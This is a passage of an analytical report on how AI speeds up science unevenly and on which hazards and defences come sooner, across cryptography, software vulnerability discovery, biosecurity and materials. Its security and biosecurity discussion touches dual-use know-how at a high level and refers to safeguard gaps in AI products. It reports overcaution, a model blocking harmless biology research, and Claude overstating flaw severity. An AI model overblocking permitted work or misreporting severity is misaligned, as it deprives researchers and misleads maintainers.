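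To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how widely batches of papers spread out. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range than other papers, and the pattern held in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Scientists also engaged 22% less with one another's work in the research that followed. The most likely cause is the availability of data, since AI use was concentrated in areas that already had plenty of it. A topic's earlier popularity and funding made almost no difference.

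The 4.63% narrowing applies to the papers that used AI, which were only 0.75% of the total, and not to science as a whole. Most of these papers used older techniques, such as image classification, and the results for language models are preliminary. The study leaves out mathematics and computer science. Scientists who used AI might have published more even without it, although the difference remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

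*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), a larger study with similar findings, examined 227 million works published between 1960 and 2024 and separated those that used AI as a method from those that only mentioned it. Research that used AI was concentrated in a few topics closely tied to computer science. Journals also retracted it more often than other research, except in some physical sciences and engineering. Retractions can reflect closer scrutiny as well as worse work, but they are a reason not to assume that tripling the number of papers triples progress.

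In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, most respondents said that AI had broadened research in their field, but about half said that it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, worries that scientists who take ideas from AI will crowd into the same popular topics. In the OpenAI study, 68% of scientists had used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, but nobody has counted how many of those ideas ended up in papers.

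If AI helps most where data are plentiful, acceleration will be uneven within fields as well as between them. AI could greatly speed up the development of protections against familiar diseases but do little for protections against previously unseen pathogens. A lack of data may also limit how much AI speeds up the development of new hazards, so the net effect on risk is uncertain.

### The evidence by field

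| Field | Time saved on tasks | Output | Finished discoveries or products | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Proof outlines in minutes instead of days or weeks | No good measurement | Several famous problems solved in autumn 2026 | Excellent for each proof, but no speed-up factor for the field |
| Software | Scientists estimate that coding would take 2.83 times as long without AI | Pull requests up 46% in the main estimate of He and colleagues; commits up 180% in Demirer and colleagues | Releases up 30%; no rise in the use of new apps | Good: records of real work and careful comparisons, but not randomised |
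| Medicine and laboratory biology | Months of puzzling cut to minutes in one selected case | Thousands of automated experiments in a few suitable tasks | One AI-designed drug in Phase 3, with approval three to four years away at best | Weak on speed: single cases without a comparison |
| Materials | No good measurement | 381,000 stable crystals predicted, of which people have made few | New materials disputed in the best-known cases | Weak: contested results and one discredited study |
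| Natural sciences together | Almost seven hours a week, by scientists' own estimate | AI users publish three times as many papers; 41% of scientists report a growing backlog | Expectations only | Large samples, but self-reports and correlations |

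## Computer security: fast discovery and slow repair

Securing a computer system takes more steps than attacking it, and AI speeds up the early steps far more than the late ones. An attacker has to find a weakness and work out how to use it. A defender has to find the weakness, confirm it, write a repair, test that the repair breaks nothing else and release it. Then everyone who uses the system has to install the repair. AI helps most with work done on a computer, such as both sides' search for weaknesses, but installation depends on millions of owners, some of whom rarely install updates.

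In May 2017, the WannaCry attack locked the files on more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a repair for its current systems 59 days earlier, and most victims could have protected themselves by installing it.

### Weaknesses in current encryption

Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. A website publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second, private key that unlocks it. In RSA, a system from the 1970s, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Multiplying 53 by 61 is easy, but finding the two factors of 3,233 is harder, and nobody has published a practical way to do it for numbers hundreds of digits long. Digital signatures use similar mathematics to prove who sent a message or released a program.

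A large quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems behind RSA and its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but relies on different problems, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently on either kind of machine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, after a selection process that began in 2016.

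On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to these standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA judged that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but he also saw no immediate threat.

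On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are not naming the algorithms or publishing their methods. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

Outsiders can only guess how serious the weaknesses are. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who thinks the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed, while RSA might be adequate for now. Two days before the companies' statement, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The *Financial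 Times* has since reported that the findings do not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (December 2026).

Secrecy gives defenders some time, though perhaps not much. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, but if two companies could find weaknesses like these within months, a third probably can too.

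### Deploying the new standards

NIST published the protection more than two years before anyone announced this hazard, so nearly all of any unprotected period will be time spent deploying it. Deployment deadlines vary widely. Executive Order 14412 of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) sets those for US government agencies, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives those for Google and for national security purchases.

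| Who | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| British organisations | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US government agencies | Exchange of secret keys in the most important systems | End of 2030 |
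| US government agencies | Digital signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 |

If a hostile group had a working attack in mid-2028, the two AI companies would already have been safe for a year, but an agency that met its 2030 deadline exactly would be exposed for two and a half years.

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish migrating "several years out". If that meant three years, they are now migrating about five times as fast. They sped up because they decided to, without needing a new invention, so deployment time is less fixed than it looks. However, both companies are young and have few old machines to replace.

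Central control also helps with repair. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, promised to help with the rest.

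Even instant deployment wouldn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, so the unprotected period for secrets can begin before an attack exists. If a file must stay secret for ten years and its owner needs four years to migrate, a file sent just before the migration ends will be safe only if no attack arrives within fourteen years of the migration's start. Nobody can forge a signature until an attack exists, which may be why US agencies have an extra year to replace signatures.

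The new standards could weaken as well. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the standards rely on that mathematics. Anthropic said the attack had no practical consequences but left the company "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) remains confident in the standards. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the British agency also thinks they are safe.

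If AI keeps finding mathematical weaknesses, the world may have to replace its cryptography repeatedly. If each replacement takes four years, a serious weakness every twenty years would leave systems exposed a fifth of the time, and one every five years would leave them exposed four fifths of the time. In the five-year case, cutting the replacement time to six months would reduce exposure to a tenth of the time. Security agencies therefore recommend "crypto-agility", building systems so that their owners can change the algorithm without rebuilding everything else.

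### Two factoring records

AI also sped up attacks on RSA in September 2026, this time through better engineering. Researchers measure progress by factoring a published series of challenge numbers, and the record had been 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September, Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's AI coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) explains that the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

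By the standard formula for the best published factoring method, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, and Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of processors could now break keys of that size. A 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum today, would take more than 30 billion times as much work as the September record. Better engineering of the same method therefore won't threaten 2,048-bit keys, though new mathematics might.

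The factoring records mainly threaten equipment that should already have been replaced. US standards have ruled out 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures since the end of 2013, so a device that still relies on them is more than a decade out of date. For systems that can't yet move to post-quantum standards, the NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Even a system with sound encryption can have software flaws, and AI has become very good at finding them. On CyberGym, an academic test, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

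In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Outsiders can count the results only for open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidates, a total that includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw Claude produced (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%.

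Repairs have come much more slowly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserved the figures for May, which allow a comparison:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known repair | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, maintainers each week received about 149 reports and released about 23 repairs. At that rate, repairing the rest would take almost four years even if no new reports arrived.

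These totals show that many repairs are slow, though they don't give an average repair time. Even if all 629 repairs were for flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, it knew of repairs for only 39% of those flaws more than five months later.

The true backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false alarms. It has withdrawn 419 findings and marked more than 1,650 as duplicates, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. Such fixes would shrink the backlog, but an attacker could also find the flaw during the wait.

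VulnCheck counts only 217 repairs, rather than 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed list, whereas 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the early figures and complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

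People have to check a finding before anyone can repair it, and Anthropic says this work limits how many it can report. Checking also shows that Claude overstates the severity of some flaws. In one comparison that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity. Several other maintainers had asked Anthropic in the spring to report flaws more slowly.

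Better evidence may speed up repair. Cornelißen's own, much smaller effort reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, each with a demonstration that maintainers could reproduce, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws. Anthropic sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects, and maintainers have fixed 12% of those flaws. Both averaged about eight reports per project, so volume alone doesn't explain the difference. But Cornelißen's projects may have been easier, or their maintainers may have had more time.

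### The advantages of defenders

Defenders can search a program for flaws before they release it, while attackers usually have to wait for the release. Defenders may also get the strongest AI models first, as the partners in Project Glasswing did. Repairing a flaw also stops every attacker who would have used it.

A company that controls its own software can also repair it quickly. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Because most browsers update themselves, Mozilla can deliver a repair to most of its users within days.

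So far, attackers have used few of the flaws that AI found. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and knows of attacks using only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous, but there could also have been few attacks because defenders repaired the dangerous flaws in time.

The most ambitious defence is a mathematical proof that a program does exactly what its designers specified. In 2009, Australian researchers completed one for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The work took about 20 person-years, including building the tools. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would need about 23,000 person-years, which nobody would pay for. If AI cut the work a hundredfold, the proof would take about 230 person-years, which a large company could afford. AI already writes long computer-checked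 proofs in mathematics, so a reduction on that scale is plausible, although the effort needed may grow faster than the length of the program.

Such a proof removes whole classes of mistakes at once, including ones that no scanner has found. But it protects only against dangers the specification covers, and it usually assumes that the hardware works correctly. It also can't make a weak algorithm secure, so a program with no bugs still leaks secrets if it uses broken encryption.

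### Old equipment and unmaintained software

All these advantages depend on a maintainer who responds and a device that can be patched. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, leaving more than a quarter without a reply. Some of the unanswered reports were recent, but others probably went to projects that no longer had anyone to read them.

Help tends to go to the projects that need it least. Anthropic's free scanning service sends its strongest models' findings to open-source projects without waiting for human review. Anthropic says in *OSS Scanner* (2026) that the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many cannot. AI-written repairs could help the others, but He and colleagues found that AI raised programmers' output much less in old projects than in new ones.

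Hardware takes even longer to fix, because the controllers in a factory or power station can stay in use for decades and some cannot accept updates at all. The NSA tells operators to identify which equipment they can't update, and warns that buying the wrong equipment now may mean "costly hardware replacement" later. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that critical infrastructure would have the most difficulty, because its operators may lack the money and staff to move quickly.

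How much this matters depends on the kind of attack. Suppose 95% of a million machines install a repair within a week and the rest never do. If the harm is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, the repair removes 95% of it within that week. But if an attacker needs only one vulnerable machine to get into a network, the remaining 50,000 leave their networks exposed until owners replace or disconnect them. Publishing the repair can even put those machines in greater danger, because attackers can learn from it that the flaw exists.

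AI probably favours defenders in new, centrally managed software and attackers in old or abandoned systems. Critical infrastructure contains many old or abandoned systems, so the average number of successful attacks could fall while the risk of the worst ones rises.

### Costly and catastrophic failures

Most security failures are costly but not catastrophic. The NotPetya attack of 2017, one of the most expensive on record, caused about $10 billion in damage by a White House estimate. Losing half of the world's output for a year would cost more than five thousand times as much and still fall short of Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation.

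The new cryptographic weaknesses also seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe directly. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit them and said the public shouldn't worry about their bank accounts. He expected the threat to remain a matter of national security.

An attack on infrastructure could be much worse. Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography helps secure cities' electrical grids as well as passwords and calls. If the power failed across a continent for months, many people would die, because water, food and hospitals depend on it. Known attacks have been far milder. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and operators restored it within six hours by working the switches by hand. Recovery would be harder if many systems failed at once and fewer of them had manual controls.

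A weakness in a widely used algorithm is more worrying in this respect than a flaw in one program, because it affects everything that uses the algorithm. Cryptography is a shared protection, like wastewater monitoring, so if it failed, many systems would become unprotected at the same time.

Security failures probably add most to catastrophic risk by making other hazards worse. False messages could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous, and a hostile group could steal years of research in a day. If the group stole the design of a dangerous pathogen or a copy of a powerful AI model, the hazard would arrive sooner without any speedup in the defenses against it.

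## Biology and materials: which dangers and defences come sooner

A hostile group that stole the design of a dangerous pathogen would still have to make the pathogen in a laboratory, and laboratory work is among the things AI speeds up least. Laboratory work also slows defenders, who must then test a new vaccine in trials, manufacture it and distribute it through clinics.

| Step | Toward harm | Toward a vaccine or drug | How much AI shortens it |
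|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing an approach and learning the methods | Choosing a target and planning the studies | A lot on both sides |
| Design | Needed only for a new agent | Needed for almost every new product | A lot for protection, less clearly for harm |
| Laboratory work | Physical, usually in secret and with few people | Physical, with trained staff and sometimes robots | A little so far |
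| Production | Physical, with no quality standards to meet | Physical, with inspected factories and millions of identical doses | Little |
| Distribution | A contagious disease spreads by itself | Approval, delivery and millions of people willing to take it | Little |

The two sides differ most in the last row. A year after regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines, more than half of the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

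Some invented durations illustrate the effect on timing. Suppose an attack takes two years of computer work and two years of physical work. The vaccine against it takes six months of computer work and three years of other work, none of which can start until the pathogen appears. If AI makes the computer work ten times faster, the attack takes 2.2 years instead of 4, while the vaccine takes 3.05 years instead of 3.5. The attack comes 45% sooner, and the wait for the vaccine is 13% shorter. People are slightly better off after any one attack than they would be without AI, but they are worse off overall if faster planning also leads more groups to attempt attacks.

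### Can AI teach beginners to do laboratory biology?

AI could increase the number of possible attackers by giving untrained people skills that now take years to learn. Written tests suggest that it already has the necessary knowledge. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, though they did worse than the AI alone.

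Laboratory results have been much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far, with 153 participants who had almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours a day in a well-equipped laboratory without a teacher or written instructions. They used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group each came from.

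Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). AI helped most with growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without. This difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching them.

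The trial could have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Forecasters in a companion study had expected 27% to finish with AI and 12% without. At the success rates Hong and colleagues saw, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. The data are compatible with AI slightly reducing the chance of success or considerably increasing it, but not with a tenfold increase.

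The trial may understate the danger because participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project, so the trial may also overstate the danger.

The models tested are also more than a year old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. One task began with planning on a computer, and the original analysis counted 56 of the people with AI as having planned correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had taken a workable plan into the laboratory, often because the AI had given them bad advice. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, whereas the earlier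 count implied 21%. The people who planned correctly may also have been the most capable, so 41% is probably too high for beginners in general. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, so a repeat of the trial with current models might well find a larger benefit.

Whether it finds a much larger one depends on how much a lack of manual skill limits beginners. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that security experts rely too much on attackers' lack of practice. The trial partly supports this argument, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells, a skill that experts had thought required a mentor. However, only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks.

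Robots could make manual skill less important. Researchers in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and operate the instruments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) reports that people still built the laboratory, prepared and refilled the chemicals, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. An attacker without such a laboratory would have to use somebody else's, and the owners might notice the misuse.

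### What AI developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic uses two danger levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. The September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts that model at CB-1 but not CB-2, a judgement Anthropic holds "with some uncertainty".

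It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which expert teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, which is about 7.5 times as long if a working day has eight hours. But no team's plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at finding literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

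OpenAI's levels are similar. "High" roughly means that a model could help people with basic training create known threats, and "Critical" that it could help experts create new ones. *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports that OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, are still at High in that field but have reached Critical in cybersecurity. The two scales measure different things, so the comparison is inexact, but we would expect this difference because biology and chemistry require more physical work than cybersecurity.

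In two outside assessments, GPT-6.2 Astra showed extensive knowledge of biology but little inventiveness. It scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, against roughly 22% for human experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That was only three points above its predecessor's score, and it scored lower than its predecessor on two other biology tests. OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic experts to try to get new and dangerous ideas out of a version without safeguards. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into anything creative or novel (quoted in Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

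One weakness of these assessments is that each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's September judgement and notes that the judgement depends on exercises with human participants. Such exercises are slow and expensive, and companies now release models every few months. Nobody can convert a score of 61% on a virology test into a probability of attack, and Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far such scores are from an estimate of real danger.

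Safeguards can also leave some users uncovered. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web covered it in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In September, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked the scientists although no law required it to. Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Trained scientists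 already have the manual skills that beginners lack, so faster planning may help them more. As of mid-2026, however, no published trial had measured how much AI helps experts with laboratory work.

### One success is enough

The strongest reason for worry is that defenders have to stop every attack. If ten groups each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Using a model, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes completing the core tasks 1.3 times as likely. If each group's chance of success rose by that factor, the combined chance would rise to 12%. If AI also led three times as many groups to try, it would be 32%. Even modest help could therefore matter a lot if it attracted many more attackers, but nobody has measured whether it does.

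Biological weapons have been hard to make even for people with money and training. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had both, attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s and is not known to have made anybody ill. The Soviet Union built a large arsenal, but employed tens of thousands of people to do it. An attacker who needs many people is more likely to be discovered, and one who works slowly gives the authorities more time to intervene. AI weakens this protection if it replaces some of those people. At present it seems better at replacing the people who read and plan than those who do the experiments.

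The same design ability can also help defenders. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect only bacteria, and doctors sometimes use them when antibiotics fail. In September 2025, researchers reported that a model trained on genetic sequences had designed working phages. *AI medicine breakthrough* (Words, 2026) reports that scientists have used AI-designed viruses to treat a person with a life-threatening bacterial infection, which they say is a first. Doctors can sometimes try an unapproved treatment on one very ill patient, but a product for general use still needs trials.

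How much the AI designed is disputed. eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, argues that the phage model was trained on many close relatives of the phage it was asked for, so it mostly reproduced a design that had already evolved. If that is right, AI is further from designing new viruses, helpful or harmful, than the headlines suggest. Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses*, reports that this research is nevertheless moving faster than the rules for it.

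Safeguards against attackers can also slow defenders down. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that its Fable 5 model blocks by about 85%, because it had been blocking so much harmless research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, notes that the model still blocks work such as virology and toxicology. People developing vaccines and antidotes need to do this work. Biomedical organisations can apply for a less restricted model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a life-science model. Vetting applicants gives defenders more help than attackers if it works, but defenders who follow the rules lose time if it is slow.

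### Protections that need no clinical trial

A vaccine trial needs people at risk of catching the disease. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, some trials began so late that too few people were still falling ill to show whether the vaccines worked. Nobody can run such a trial against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

Clean air, respirators and early detection don't depend on knowing the pathogen, so people can put them in place years in advance, in principle leaving no unprotected period. They need safety tests and certification, but not trials that wait for thousands of volunteers to be exposed to a disease.

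Air filters lower the amount of virus that people breathe in. If an infected person releases virus into a room at a steady rate, its concentration settles at

concentration = release rate / (room volume × air changes per hour)

where an air change means replacing or cleaning a roomful of air. In a room with one air change an hour, a filter that adds four more reduces the concentration to a fifth.

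Several partial protections can together stop an epidemic. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If cleaner air prevents 40% of those infections and respirators prevent half of the rest, each person infects 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 others and the epidemic shrinks. Neither measure would be enough alone. The percentages are invented, and real ones would depend on where people catch the disease and whether they wear respirators. Clean indoor air does not prevent diseases from spreading through food or mosquitoes.

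Germicidal ultraviolet light kills microbes in the air. American schools tested it in the 1930s and 1940s, and in one measles epidemic far fewer children in classrooms with lamps caught the disease. Later school trials had less success, partly because children also infected one another on buses and elsewhere. Conventional germicidal light can harm skin and eyes, so installers point it at the upper part of a room. A newer kind, far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength and hardly penetrates living skin, which may make it safe to shine on people. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported that far-UVC removed airborne bacteria from a room-sized chamber as fast as 184 air changes an hour would have. The reduction may be smaller in a furnished room full of people. Far-UVC also produces some ozone, which is bad for the lungs.

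Sequencing-based detection involves reading the genetic material in wastewater or travellers' samples and looking for anything unusual, including pathogens that have no specific test. It doesn't prevent infections, but it gives people more time to use other protections. If infections double every three days, a method that detects an outbreak at a tenth of the size gives about ten days' more warning, because growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings. Delivering the samples two days faster adds another two days. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina argues in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that surveillance will have to keep pace with what AI makes possible.

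| Protection | Clinical trials? | What AI research can hasten | What mainly needs money and work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and drugs | Yes | Design and the choice of candidates | Trials, factories, delivery |
| Air filtration | No | Little, since good filters exist | Buying, fitting and replacing filters |
| Germicidal light | No, but long-term safety studies | More efficient lamps, models of air flow | Lamps, installation, safety measurements |
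| Respirators | No, but certification | Better fit and comfort | Stockpiles and training |
| Sequencing-based detection | No | Recognising unfamiliar sequences, cheaper analysis | Sampling sites, sequencing machines, staff |

AI research can help most with detection, because deciding whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous is a computational task. It can help least with filters and respirators, where the main obstacle is a lack of funding. Reusable respirators cost about $40 each, so supplying 50 million essential workers would cost about $2 billion, less than the estimated cost of developing one new drug.

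The balance between attack and defence therefore depends partly on budgets. A government that installed these protections over the next five years would have them whether or not AI sped up biology. If it waited for an AI-designed vaccine instead, the slow steps would all come after the outbreak began.

### Dangers and defences that need new materials

Far-UVC light is one protection that a better material would improve. Today's lamps use a glowing gas. Light-emitting diodes would be smaller and sturdier, but at these wavelengths they still turn only a very small share of their electricity into light. AI might speed up the search for a better semiconductor, or for a better way to grow the existing ones, but someone would still have to manufacture and install the diodes.

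New materials could improve other protections too. Chemists have made tens of thousands of metal–organic frameworks, crystals full of tiny pores, and some can trap toxic gases. AI can predict which ones might suit a gas mask, but it can't as easily predict whether they would survive damp air or cost too much. New materials could also help sensors detect smaller traces of explosives or radioactive substances. As with other materials, AI will probably propose many more candidates than laboratories can make.

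Stronger or more heat-resistant materials could make some weapons easier to produce, which is why export-control lists already cover certain alloys and fibres. But a nuclear weapon would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a new alloy might at most make the plants that produce them somewhat cheaper or smaller. A discovery would have to remove the need for those materials to make nuclear weapons easy to build, as in Bostrom's example of a black ball, and no published results from AI materials research suggest that this is possible.

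Chemical weapons depend more on new molecules than on new materials. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that their drug-design software could propose 40,000 possibly toxic molecules in under six hours. They made none of them, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Several highly toxic agents have been known for decades in any case, and the difficulties are obtaining ingredients, making the agents and surviving the work.

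There is very little evidence about materials and catastrophic risk. There is no trial comparable to the one by Hong and colleagues, and nobody has counted how many dangerous or protective technologies depend on a material that doesn't yet exist. The slow steps in developing both kinds of technology suggest that AI will change the timing less here than in computer security, but this is an inference from how the work is done and has not been measured.

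Mask makers ran short of melt-blown fabric during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, although manufacturers had known how to make it for decades. To make more, the fabric manufacturers needed more machines, which took months to build.

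## AI safety research compared with AI capability research

Most AI research, whether on capability or safety, happens on computers, so it doesn't have to wait for trials and factories as a new vaccine does. Capability research makes AI systems better at tasks, and a very capable system is the hazard here. Safety research is the protection against that hazard. It looks for ways AI systems could cause harm and tries to prevent them. Much of it is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend even when nobody is checking.

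Physical work can't explain much of any difference in speed between AI safety research and capability research. If safety research falls behind, the most likely reason is that its results are harder to check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that AI could speed up capability research enormously while safety research still depends on "slow, scarce humans".

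### How people check the work

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people judge the results. The easiest kind to judge is what he calls "number go up", where a score either improves or doesn't. Capability research has many such scores, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. "Normal science" takes more judgement, because people must decide what an experiment means, but further experiments can settle many disputes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can judge the work only by thinking and arguing about it.

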